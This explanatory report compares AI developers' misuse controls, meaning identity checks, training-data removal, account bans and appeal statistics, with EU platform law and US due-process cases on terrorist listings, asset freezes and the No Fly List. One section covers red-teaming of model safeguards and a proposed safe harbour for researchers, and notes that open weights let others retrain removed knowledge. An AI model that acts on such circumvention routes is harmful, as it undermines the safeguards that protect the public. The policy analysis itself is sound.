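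horiyuko157, in *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, reports a similar warning after ordinary work on web pages. A reply signed "Mark G." guessed that an editing program the user had built might have resembled misuse. It pointed to the appeal form but cautioned that details of the detection might not be available. Outsiders cannot tell whether either warning was justified, because only OpenAI knows what its system detected. Two complaints also say little about how often appeals succeed across the service.

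There is a good case for verifying the user's identity. If OpenAI asked a penetration tester to explain a flagged prompt, the tester would say that the client had agreed to the work, and an attacker would say the same. Verification gives the company a person it can hold responsible and who would find it harder to return after a ban. Explaining flags in detail would also help attackers learn which wording to avoid, while an identity check reveals nothing about the classifier.

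However, a passport does not show that its holder has permission to test a particular bank's network. OpenAI expects that some malicious users could pass the vetting, that its identity-checking contractor could make mistakes and that banned users could return under new names. The identity check therefore works mainly as a deterrent. It is a reasonable response to someone whose work is high-risk dual use. It helps much less for the developer with the export tool, who complained that the work did not belong in the category at all. Proving their identity would not correct that error or teach them how to avoid the next warning.

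Naming the conversation and the rule would have helped with both. This would give attackers some information, but far less than the classifier's score or threshold would. A person who has just sent a handful of prompts can often guess which one triggered the flag anyway, while an honest developer who has sent hundreds of routine requests can't guess as easily.

The identity check also burdens people who pass it. In the forum thread *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a user who pays $2,400 a year objected to providing government identification and a video of their face through an outside company, Persona. This is a lot to ask of someone who only wants to get back the service they had before the flag, especially if the flag was wrong. Security researchers may have particular reasons to keep their names out of another company's database, since some investigate criminals or governments.

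Passing the check does not guarantee quick or lasting access. OpenAI says the timing depends on a broader review. It once corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed Blue access from the affected users. It apologised and called this its own error, but asked them to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval.

OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, so skilled testers in excluded regions cannot qualify, whatever their credentials. It also rejects individuals under 18. Large organisations can apply separately through their OpenAI representatives, while freelancers must meet the individual requirements.

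OpenAI has widened access for some of these groups. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). Later that month it offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to protect civilian infrastructure. Both steps favour defenders whose importance the company or a government has already recognised, and do little for independent researchers who find flaws in software that nobody asked them to examine.

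### A restriction built into the model

Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, took another approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. This treats all users alike, so Moonshot does not have to judge their intentions, and they do not have to show a passport or worry about strikes for writing an export tool. But defenders lose the same knowledge as attackers, and a penetration tester who gets a poor answer has no decision to appeal and no higher tier to apply for. The tester may not know whether the missing training data is to blame or the question was too hard. They can still argue that Moonshot removed too much, but if the company agreed, it would have to train the model further or wait for the next version.

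But Kimi's weights are public, so any team with enough skill and computing power, including attackers, could train some of the missing knowledge back in without asking Moonshot. OpenAI predicted in February that capable open-weight models would soon be widely available, and a researcher Daybreak turns away can now download one.

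## Account bans, appeals and the EU's rules on reasons and complaints

A ban ends all of a user's work with a developer's models, including work unrelated to the restricted subject. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many of those bans it reverses on appeal. A European Union law requires some online services to give reasons for such decisions and hear complaints about them, but it covers only parts of what AI developers offer.

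### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. The series starts with the second half of 2024, for which Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts. The percentages below are calculated from the company's rounded totals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all bans reversed |
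|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic granted about one appeal in 35 in the first half of 2025 and about one in 30 in the second half. In the first half of 2026 the rate rose to more than one in ten (10.6%), while the share of banned users who appealed barely changed. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. The true success rate could also be higher, because some of the 398,000 appeals may still have been undecided at the end of June.

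### Why the figures do not give an error rate

The error rate is the share of all bans that were wrong under Anthropic's own rules. Using 0.37% as that rate assumes that every unappealed ban was correct, while using 10.6% assumes that the people who appealed were typical of everyone Anthropic banned. For the first half of 2026, the lower rate implies 42,000 wrongful bans and the higher one about 1.2 million. Neither figure is decisive, as with the reversal rates in Eldridge's case.

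Anthropic bans people for breaking its usage policy, breaking its terms of service or signing up from a country it does not serve, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. The published total combines all these grounds and probably includes many fake accounts created in bulk, whose owners would not bother to appeal. If such accounts caused most of the jump in bans in 2026, they would hold down the share of bans reversed even if Anthropic were treating genuine customers worse than before.

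People who appeal differ from those who do not, and it is hard to tell which way this skews the result. Innocent users have more reason to appeal, but they may move to a competitor instead, and users who broke the rules lose little by trying.

Anthropic tells users whose accounts it has disabled that its Safeguards team can investigate why. It does not specify whether the reviewer reconsiders the whole case, corrects only obvious mistakes or sometimes gives a rule-breaker a second chance, so a reversal may not mean that the ban was a mistake. The same team designs the systems that detect violations, and its reviewers may therefore share the assumptions that led to a mistaken ban.

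An outside audit could measure the error rate directly. The auditors would draw a random sample from all bans, including those nobody appealed, and compare each account's activity with the written rule. They should not know whether Anthropic later reversed the ban. Two auditors should judge each case separately, which would show how often the rule leaves room for disagreement. They would also need to ask users for context that the prompts leave out. With 2,000 cases, an error rate of about 2% would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points.

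One overall sample would still give little information about small groups. If one banned user in a thousand were a virologist, 2,000 cases would include about two. The auditors would therefore need separate samples for each ground for banning, including suspected weapons work, and for professional users. They should also check accounts that Anthropic left open, because a company can reduce wrongful bans by banning fewer people. Even a good audit would check only whether bans followed the rules, so a ban under an overly broad rule would count as correct.

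### What the Digital Services Act requires

Unlike the US guarantee of due process, the EU's Digital Services Act puts duties on companies. In the text from the Council of the European Union (2022), the duties increase with the type of service:

- Article 14 applies to all "intermediary services", which transmit or store other people's information. Their terms must explain in plain language what they restrict, how they use algorithms and human reviewers, and how their complaint procedure works. They must enforce these restrictions objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights.
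- Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. When they restrict a user's content, service or account because of something the user provided, they owe that person a specific statement of reasons. It must give the facts, the rule and why the content breaks it, any use of automation, and the ways to challenge the decision.
- Article 20 applies to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public. For at least six months after a decision, users can complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not decide "solely on the basis of automated means".
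- Article 21 lets those users take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. It normally has 90 days to decide, and users pay little or nothing. Its decisions do not bind the platform.

Small companies are exempt from the last two duties unless their platform is very large.

These rights mostly take effect after the decision. A company must send its reasons by the time the restriction starts, but does not have to hear from the user first. By contrast, the American court in Hesai's case required a chance to respond before the listing became final.

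Even so, Article 17 would help someone like the developer whose export tool led to a "Cyber Abuse" warning from OpenAI. If the article applied to a company that suspended such an account, the company would have to identify the facts and the rule it relied on. The article does not mention warnings. It covers suspending a service "in part", but leaves unclear whether that includes sending a user's requests to a weaker model.

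Article 20 may also guarantee less human review than it seems to. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the word "supervision" could allow staff to oversee the complaint system without examining every complaint. On that reading, software could handle most complaints as long as people checked how it was working.

Article 15 comes closest to the audit described above. It requires yearly reports that include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said that trained staff typically review violations that can lead to a terminated account, and that experts check their work. For the software that moderates customised versions of ChatGPT, it cited a 42% improvement on an internal test. Neither statement shows how many decisions were wrong. OpenAI also said that a person reviews appeals.

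Outside these EU reports, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page covers government data requests and child-safety reports but gives no totals for bans or appeals. The company's EU data for 2025 are in separate spreadsheets. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the data record warnings as suspensions of service, so the number of suspensions is not the number of people who lost access.

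A formal channel may also work badly in practice. The Act requires companies to offer users a contact route that does not rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* help page sends EU users to an AI chat window and also lists a telephone number. In 2025 a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful content through OpenAI's EU form. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the 20 reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test used only one account and covered content reports rather than ban appeals, but users who appeal have similar reason to worry that they will get no reply.

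### Which AI features the Act covers

A private conversation with a chatbot does not clearly fit any of the Act's types of service. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT hosts its users' prompts, because it stores them and users expect to return to earlier conversations. They cite other scholars who disagree, arguing that the model, not the user, writes the text people come for. OpenAI's duty to give a statement of reasons when it suspends someone over a private prompt depends on whether ChatGPT counts as hosting that prompt.

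Lorente and Gardhouse do not think private prompts make ChatGPT an online platform, even if it is a hosting service, because the public cannot find the prompts. They reach a different conclusion about most custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users build and can publish in a searchable catalogue. A user therefore has a stronger right to complain when OpenAI removes their published GPT than when it blocks their biology question. OpenAI accepts Article 20 complaints about "certain moderation decisions", but its cover letter does not specify which ones.

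Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also states that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the Act, and its overview does not list them. It describes safety training and prompt classifiers as protections for aspects outside the Act. If that is right, a European biologist whose ordinary chat triggers a filter probably has no right to a statement of reasons. Anthropic put its EU audience in the six months to October 2025 well below 45 million monthly users, the level at which the European Commission can impose the strictest duties.

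ChatGPT has passed that level. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service in the strictest tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web to answer queries. From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses to society, undergo independent audits every year and give outside researchers access to data.

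ChatGPT's designation does not give its users the complaint rights in Articles 20 and 21, which apply to online platforms but not to search engines. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms at the same time. People whom Reddit suspends over their posts can go to an outside dispute body, but ChatGPT's new status does not give that right to people whom OpenAI suspends over private chats.

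The new duties may not extend to ordinary chat either. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They think the chat function might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Those risks include effects on fundamental rights, so OpenAI might have to consider whether its filters block too much legitimate information. This could help people who object to how a category is defined, but it would not restore anyone's account.

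### Results from outside dispute bodies

Social media users have used their complaint rights to challenge 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to Commission figures summarised in Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved.

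Both rates are much higher than Anthropic's 10.6%. But they cover disputes over single posts as well as accounts, and the people who reach an outside body are an even less random sample than those who fill in a company's form.

Outside review depends heavily on evidence from the company, as the results of one such body, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, show. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) covers its first months, from November 2024 to August 2025, when more than three-quarters of some 1,500 decisions went against the platform. That share overstates how often platforms were wrong, because the centre often ruled for users when a platform sent it no information. In other disputes, the missing material prevented a decision. Dawn reported that the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube because YouTube sent it no content.

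In the year to March 2026, the centre received 24,000 disputes, more than 12,000 of them within its remit, and decided over 10,000, according to RTÉ. The centre overturned 70% of 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, according to Euronews (2026). In the overturned cases the platforms had restricted too little, so the figure is not evidence of wrongful bans.

Account bans were the biggest issue people brought to Appeals Centre Europe that year, MyJoyOnline reports, and they were also the hardest to review. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of suspension cases, platforms were "unable or unwilling" to provide the content it needed for an independent review. Without that content, reviewers cannot see why the company acted, so the right to outside review does users little good.

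Appeals Centre Europe does not yet take disputes about chatbots. Its *Transparenzbericht* (2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. A body that reviewed AI bans would have to read private conversations, some of which might contain dangerous technical details, so it would need secure storage and reviewers who know biology or computer security. Users could supply some evidence themselves. Anthropic lets people export their data after a ban, though it may limit the export depending on the violation.

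### Safety researchers who lose their accounts

Researchers who test safeguards have to ask a model for help with a weapon to find out whether it will refuse. Their requests do fall into the restricted category, and a reviewer who applied the rules correctly would uphold the ban, so these researchers need an exception to the rules.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that AI developers offer researchers two protections. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The first protection is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test models in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. Because this promise would not reopen a closed account, the paper also proposes a technical safe harbour against suspension. Independent reviewers would assess researchers'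 requests for access, and researchers who lost their accounts could appeal.

The case for independent review is that a company choosing its own testers can leave out those most likely to embarrass it. Researchers who fear losing their accounts may also avoid certain tests or keep quiet about what they find. The main objection is that attackers can call themselves researchers too. An independent reviewer could ask for a research plan written before the tests began and check whether the person reported the flaws to the developer. People without an institution's support would find it harder to meet these requirements. Review would also not make every test safe, since even an honest researcher could obtain weapons instructions from a model.

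Developers have since relaxed some limits for people they approve, through programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack its early classifiers. These arrangements let some people do work that might otherwise get their accounts banned, but the company still chooses who takes part. Neither Anthropic's appeals page nor OpenAI's report for 2024 describes a separate appeals process or an outside reviewer for suspended researchers.

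Under the Digital Services Act, national regulators, not OpenAI, decide who counts as a "vetted researcher". From January 2027, vetted researchers can request data from OpenAI to study the risks that ChatGPT poses to society. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that researchers without this status, including those at nonprofits, will have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Access to data might help researchers investigate whether a filter blocks one profession more than others, but it does not permit them to send prohibited prompts, nor does it protect their accounts if they do.

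## US terrorist designations and asset freezes

American courts require more due process from the State Department than EU law requires from online services. Before the department puts a group with a presence in the United States on its terrorist list, it must normally show the group the unclassified evidence and consider the group's reply. Courts allow the Treasury to freeze assets before explaining why, because an owner who is warned could move them. Both departments also use classified evidence, and judges have had to decide how much of it a listed group may see.

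### How the State Department lists a group

Congress created the list in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. The Secretary of State must make three findings, which the D.C. Circuit's *In re People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran* (2012) sets out:

- the organisation is foreign;
- it takes part in terrorism or terrorist activity, or still has both the means and the intention to;
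- this activity threatens the security of US nationals or the national security of the United States.

The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges to these designations.

Terrorist activity includes hijacking, kidnapping, assassination, using guns or explosives to endanger people or property, and raising money for such acts. "National security" covers foreign relations and economic interests as well as defence, so violence that merely complicates American diplomacy could satisfy the third criterion.

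Once the Secretary of State has listed a group, the Treasury may freeze its assets in the United States, and its members may not enter the country. Anyone who knowingly gives the group "material support or resources" commits a crime that carried up to 15 years in prison in 2012. The defendant may not argue at trial that the Secretary was wrong to list the group.

The Secretary bases the decision on an "administrative record", a file of evidence that is usually partly classified. Under the Act as Congress wrote it, this file could consist entirely of press stories, internet material and third-hand accounts. The Secretary had to notify certain members of Congress in advance, but not the group. Once designated, the group had 30 days to challenge the decision in the D.C. Circuit, where the judges could review only the Secretary's file, including the classified parts that the group could not read.

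### The finding that judges will not review

The foreign terrorist organizations that Secretary of State Madeleine Albright designated in October 1997 included the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (PMOI), a dissident group that wanted to overthrow the Iranian government, and the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka. Both groups challenged their designations in court and lost in *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (Randolph, 1999).

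The judges refused to review the third criterion, whether a group threatens national security. Relying on a 1948 Supreme Court decision about overseas airline routes, they held that this is a political judgement that courts are not equipped to make. Judge Randolph accepted that the Secretary's finding might be "completely irrational", but wrote that the court could not say so. The court could review the other two findings, because a failure on either would be enough to strike down the designation.

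A group that denies being a threat is technically arguing that it was misclassified. But the criterion is so broad that the Secretary largely decides what the category covers. When judges decline to examine the Secretary's judgement, nobody outside the executive and Congress can correct what it covers. An AI developer could get much the same result by restricting requests that "in our judgement pose a serious risk", because an appeal reviewer would have little to check.

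Even on the other two criteria, whether the groups were foreign and whether they engaged in terrorism, the court asked only if the Secretary had enough information, taken at face value, to conclude that they were met. Randolph warned that what the court itself recounted about the two groups "may or may not be facts", because it came from untested hearsay. The court also held that a foreign group with no property or presence in the United States has no constitutional rights there, so neither group could claim due process.

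### Notice before the decision

That last obstacle disappeared because in 1999 Secretary of State Albright listed the National Council of Resistance of Iran as an alias of the PMOI. The Council had an office in the National Press Building in Washington and claimed an interest in a small bank account. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (Sentelle, 2001), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the two were one organisation. It concluded, contrary to what the government wanted, that the Council's presence in the United States was also the PMOI's, so both could invoke due process.

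The Council also objected that the Act does not mention aliases. This argument about the scope of the category failed because accepting it would have let a group escape its designation by changing its name.

Neither group had received notice, seen any of the evidence or had a chance to add to the file. The government replied that court review afterwards was enough. It added that the Secretary consults the Attorney General and the Treasury Secretary before designating a group and informs Congress. Judge Sentelle did not see how officials consulting one another could replace notice to the group.

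Applying the *Mathews* factors, Sentelle considered separately what process a group should get and when it should get it, which the government had treated as one question. He accepted that national security justified withholding classified evidence, but saw no reason why the Secretary could not write to the group beforehand, enclose the unclassified material and invite a reply. The PMOI had already been on the list for two years, so such a letter was very unlikely to tip it off.

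The court therefore required the Secretary to give a group that has constitutional rights notice of the planned designation, disclose the unclassified evidence, and let the group respond at least in writing before designating it. The group is not entitled to anything like a trial. The Secretary may delay these steps by showing the court a specific need for secrecy or speed.

The groups did not have to prove that a hearing would have changed the outcome. Sentelle conceded that the court had no reason to presume they had evidence that would change the Secretary's mind, but it also could not presume that they had none. This seems right, because the Act limits judges to a file that the Secretary compiled without the groups' input, so judges cannot know what the groups would have said.

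The court left the designations in force while the Secretary repeated the process. The PMOI replied under the new procedure, but the Secretary still kept it on the list that time, and the D.C. Circuit (2003) upheld the decision.

### Answering evidence one has not seen

Designations originally expired after two years unless the Secretary renewed them. In 2004 Congress made them indefinite, so a listed group now has to petition for removal, with evidence that its circumstances have changed. If it never petitions, the Secretary must review the listing after five years, but no court can review that decision.

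The PMOI petitioned in July 2008, saying that it had renounced violence in 2001, that it had handed its weapons to American forces in Iraq in 2003, and that Britain had removed it from the British terrorist list. Secretary Condoleezza Rice denied the petition in January 2009.

In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that the department had fallen short of what the court required in 2001. This time the group had met officials and submitted its own evidence, but the department gave it the unclassified part of the file only after the decision, as a heavily redacted 20-page summary with exhibits. A group that does not know the case against it can submit plenty of evidence without addressing the allegations that matter.

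During the lawsuit, the department declassified more material, including an allegation that the PMOI had trained women to carry out suicide attacks in Karbala. The group called the allegation implausible, but by then it could make that argument only to judges, who do not decide which intelligence reports are true. The Secretary had not indicated whether she believed the Karbala reports, and the file also contained another report whose ultimate sources were, by its own account, unknown.

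The court told the Secretary to state which sources she relied on and which part of the statutory definition each piece of information supported. For example, the file mentioned an indictment for fraudulent fundraising without explaining whether the fraud was itself terrorist activity or only a sign that the group could engage in it later. A group replying to the first charge would dispute what the money was for, but in reply to the second it might show that the money had run out.

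The department argued that it could not collect a file from several agencies and declassify it within the 180 days the law allowed for deciding a petition. The judges replied that a deadline cannot override the Constitution. They suggested that the Secretary could keep a group on the list provisionally and decide again after hearing from it, as an earlier Secretary had done.

The department also argued that its failure was harmless, because the "heart" of the case was classified and the PMOI could never have seen it. But its lawyer had admitted that the Secretary relied on the whole file. The court added that a convincing answer to the unclassified evidence might change how the Secretary read the classified evidence. For instance, if the PMOI showed that an informant was wrong about an unclassified fact, the Secretary would have less reason to believe the informant's classified claims.

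Judge Karen Henderson agreed with the result but thought the classified evidence alone was strong enough to justify the listing. She would have upheld it had she been confident that the Secretary relied only on that evidence. The court left open whether a designation can depend critically on evidence the group never sees. This is a large gap, because the right to answer the unclassified evidence helps a group least when its case depends on the classified evidence.

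### A deadline for the Secretary

The PMOI won in court in 2010, and the court sent the case back to the Secretary. By June 2012, about 600 days later, the Secretary, by then Hillary Clinton, had neither granted nor refused the petition, and the group could not appeal without a refusal.

The government argued that judges should not rank one petition above the emergencies a Secretary of State constantly handles. The D.C. Circuit replied that Congress knew about those demands when it set the 180-day limit. It called the delay "egregious" and said it would set aside the designation if the Secretary did not act within four months.

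The court left the decision to the Secretary of State. She could meet the four-month deadline by refusing to take the PMOI off the list, and the group could then challenge the refusal. The judges also turned down the PMOI's request for a 30-day limit, partly because the group was moving out of its camp in Iraq and the Secretary wanted to see how the move went. The State Department took the PMOI off the list in late September 2012, days before the deadline.

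The 2001 and 2010 rulings still govern, and Garcia applied both to Hesai in August 2026.

### Freezing a charity's money

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs a separate list. After the September 2001 attacks, President Bush ordered OFAC to freeze the property of people and organisations that support terrorists, act for them or are "otherwise associated" with them, so a group can be listed without committing violence itself.

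In February 2004 OFAC froze the assets of a small Islamic charity in Ashland, Oregon, and announced an investigation. The charity shared its name and some of its leaders with the much larger Al Haramain Islamic Foundation in Saudi Arabia. According to *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (Graber, 2012), OFAC gave the charity no reasons for seven months. OFAC specifically requested only one item, a copy of a Koran that the charity had distributed.

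The charity had to guess what it was accused of. It correctly guessed that a donation of more than $150,000 for Chechnya might be a problem, but it also wrongly guessed that distributing Korans might be. The developer whose export tool led to a "Cyber Abuse" warning from OpenAI was in a similar position, though with far less to lose.

OFAC formally designated the charity in September 2004, and a press release mentioned the Chechen money. When OFAC renewed the designation in February 2008, it gave three reasons. Two of them had not appeared in the press release, and both concerned who owned or controlled the charity.

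The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted that OFAC could freeze the money without warning, since it could otherwise be moved abroad within hours. The charity did not dispute this. But that risk ended once the money was frozen, so it did not justify OFAC's near silence over the next four years. Judge Graber held that OFAC owed the charity a timely statement of its reasons, which could be brief, unless national security prevented it. OFAC argued that the charity had correctly guessed some of the reasons, but the court held that an opportunity to guess was not adequate notice.

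The court also found that OFAC should have obtained a warrant before freezing the property of an American organisation inside the United States. Unlike advance notice, a warrant lets a judge check the government's grounds before the freeze without alerting the owner.

Even so, the charity lost its due process claim. The Ninth Circuit required it to show that with proper notice it "could have, and plausibly would have" undermined the designation. After reading the whole file, including the classified part, the judges were confident that OFAC would have reached the same conclusion. They had some basis for this, since the charity had already answered the Chechen allegation and could not change its historical ties to the Saudi organisation. But the charity had to prove that it could have rebutted evidence it had never seen, a burden the D.C. Circuit had declined to impose on the PMOI.

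### Ways to disclose secret evidence

The charity argued that OFAC should not use classified evidence without disclosing it. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument, as had every other federal court to consider it, because the rule would force OFAC either to reveal intelligence or to take no action against a supporter of terrorism. Graber was more receptive to the charity's fallback position, that OFAC should at least reduce the unfairness where it safely could. The opinion considers two ways of doing so.

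One option is an unclassified summary, which might tell the charity that the concern is a particular payment or director without revealing who reported it. The charity could then produce a bank record or a resignation letter. But sometimes even the subject of the concern is secret, and a summary that protects it may be too vague for the charity to answer.

The other option is to let the charity's lawyer read the documents, after a security clearance and under a court order against disclosure. The lawyer can test the reasoning and notice when a document contradicts the public record. But a lawyer who may not repeat the contents cannot ask the client whether they are true, and often only the client would know that an alleged meeting never took place. Graber acknowledges that disclosure even to a few cleared lawyers has led to leaks of military secrets.

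OFAC did not claim that either method would have endangered security in this case, but argued that using them for everyone on its list would overwhelm the agency. Graber was unconvinced because very few listed people seemed to respond to OFAC at all, and because OFAC had already written a three-page unclassified summary for another charity.

That charity was KindHearts, in Toledo, Ohio. OFAC froze its assets pending an investigation and gave it no reasons for about 34 months. In August 2009 a federal trial judge ruled that the freeze had violated the charity's rights. In *KindHearts v. Geithner* (2010), the Northern District of Ohio then decided the remedy. According to Graber, the government first had to declassify or summarise its secret evidence. If that was impossible or not enough, it had to let a lawyer with a security clearance see it.

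KindHearts won its challenge to how OFAC had treated it but had less success in challenging the rules themselves. According to the court filing reproduced in Justia's *Kindhearts For Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. vs. Paulsen. et al*, the judge dismissed its claims that OFAC's authority was too vague and that freezing assets during an investigation always violates due process.

The case ended in a settlement. According to the Charity & Security Network, Treasury agreed to remove KindHearts from its list and pay the charity's legal fees, and neither side admitted wrongdoing. This was a limited victory for a working charity, because the freeze had already lasted for years.

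### Asking the Treasury to think again

A person on OFAC's list can petition to be removed under 31 CFR 501.807, either by disputing the original grounds or by arguing that they no longer apply. OFAC, the same office that made the listing, reviews the petition and may ask for more information. The petitioner may request a meeting, but OFAC can decline to hold one before it finishes its review, according to the text published by FindLaw. OFAC must give a written decision, but the regulation sets no deadline.

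The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) has a separate procedure for people whose money a bank has blocked because they share a name with someone on the list. They argue only that the listing refers to someone else, which is usually far easier to prove than that the listing is wrong.

The Oregon charity asked for reconsideration in early 2005 and repeatedly asked OFAC for an explanation. It had received no answer when it sued in August 2007. Three months later OFAC wrote that it intended to keep the charity on the list and offered a last chance to submit documents. The final decision came in February 2008, about three years after the charity's first request. The State Department decided the PMOI's 2008 petition within its 180-day limit, but skipped the disclosure that the Constitution required. Deadlines help, but an agency may meet them by leaving out the hearing.

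These cases are lawsuits, and petitions that end in court have probably gone worse than most. Their outcomes are also unrepresentative. OFAC kept the Oregon charity on its list, KindHearts came off through a settlement, and the PMOI came off the State Department's list only after a court threatened to remove it.

OFAC has made it somewhat easier to apply for delisting. In June 2026 it opened an online portal for petitions, according to Global Sanctions' *US De-listing*. A listed person can also use the portal to request a "courtesy document" that explains the basis for the listing. This addresses the Oregon charity's main complaint, but the explanation comes after the listing and only on request.

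### The critics and the government's reply

The ACLU of Ohio, which helped to represent KindHearts, objected that OFAC had shut down the charity for more than 31 months simply by saying it was "under investigation". On this view, an investigation punishes a charity whatever its outcome, because a charity that cannot pay its staff cannot survive. Graber similarly argues that designation leaves an American organisation "financially defunct" indefinitely.

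Lawyers for the Oregon charity, including David Cole, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued that withholding reasons and evidence corrupts the whole proceeding, so a court should not ask whether the error changed the outcome. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, but the objection has force. If an agency can ignore the procedure and still win whenever its file looks strong, it has less reason to follow the procedure. The file will also look stronger because nobody has answered it.

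The government responds by citing speed, secrecy and workload. Speed and secrecy are convincing reasons for the initial freeze and for withholding informants' names. They do little to justify withholding a statement of reasons for years, and in the Oregon case OFAC's lawyer did not claim that timely notice had been impossible. The workload argument would be stronger if many listed people asked for explanations.

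The Department of Justice (2012) decided not to take the Oregon case to the Supreme Court. Attorney General Eric Holder cited the case's particular facts and its unfinished parts. The Court therefore could not use the case to choose between the Ninth Circuit's and the D.C. Circuit's approaches to harmless errors.

Most of those on OFAC's list probably gain nothing from these rulings. Graber understood from both sides that many of them, and likely most, are neither American citizens nor American organisations. Foreigners and foreign organisations without property or a presence in the United States have no due process rights there. A foreign charity in that position can file a petition and request the courtesy document, but it probably has no constitutional right to reasons or a reply.

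## The No Fly List

People on the US government's No Fly List may not board commercial flights to, from, within or over the United States. Of all official designations, it most resembles an AI misuse filter. Officials put people on the list because of what they think those people may do in future, whereas the State Department based its case against the PMOI largely on past attacks. The grounds are often secret, and many people first learn of their listing when an airline turns them away. The list goes further than a filter because it judges a person rather than a request, and the ban has no end date.

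### How officials add a name

The FBI and other agencies nominate people, and the Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI administers, decides whom to include. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) then enforces the list at airports. Fisher (2019), in *Kashem v. Barr*, sets out the standard. The centre must have "reasonable suspicion" that the person poses a threat of one of the following:

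- terrorism against an aircraft, or another threat to airlines, passengers or aviation security;
- domestic terrorism against the US homeland;
- international terrorism against US government facilities abroad or the people who work there;
- any violent act of terrorism that the person is "operationally capable" of carrying out.

Reasonable suspicion requires more than a hunch; an official needs specific intelligence from which they can reasonably infer that someone is a threat. The standard is still low, so officials may list someone who might be dangerous even if they think the person probably is not, much as a classifier with a low threshold blocks requests that are probably harmless.

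The government can put someone on the No Fly List on reasonable suspicion, the same standard police need to stop someone briefly in the street. In the Kashem case, neither side could cite a precedent that clearly settled whether reasonable suspicion could justify an indefinite flight ban. Judge Fisher accepted the standard because Congress had told the TSA to stop passengers who "may be" a threat, and so had decided how to divide the risk of error between travellers and the public. No legislature has made that choice for the thresholds AI developers set for their classifiers.

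### The wrong boxes on Rahinah Ibrahim's form

In November 2004 an FBI agent named Kelley filled in a watchlist form for Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford. Just Security explains that the form asked agents to tick the lists on which a person should not appear. Kelley instead ticked the lists on which she should appear, and so put her on the No Fly List by mistake.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014), Ibrahim arrived at San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter on 2 January 2005. Ibrahim needed a wheelchair because she was recovering from surgery. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. The screening centre quickly concluded that she did not belong on the No Fly List, and she flew the next day.

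Later that month the State Department revoked her student visa. An official there guessed that she would probably qualify for a new one, but said the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later". In March she could not board a flight back to the United States. She filed a complaint, and about a year later the TSA replied that it had corrected its records where warranted, without telling her whether there had been a mistake. When she applied for another visa in 2009, a consular officer refused it and wrote "(Terrorist)" on the form.

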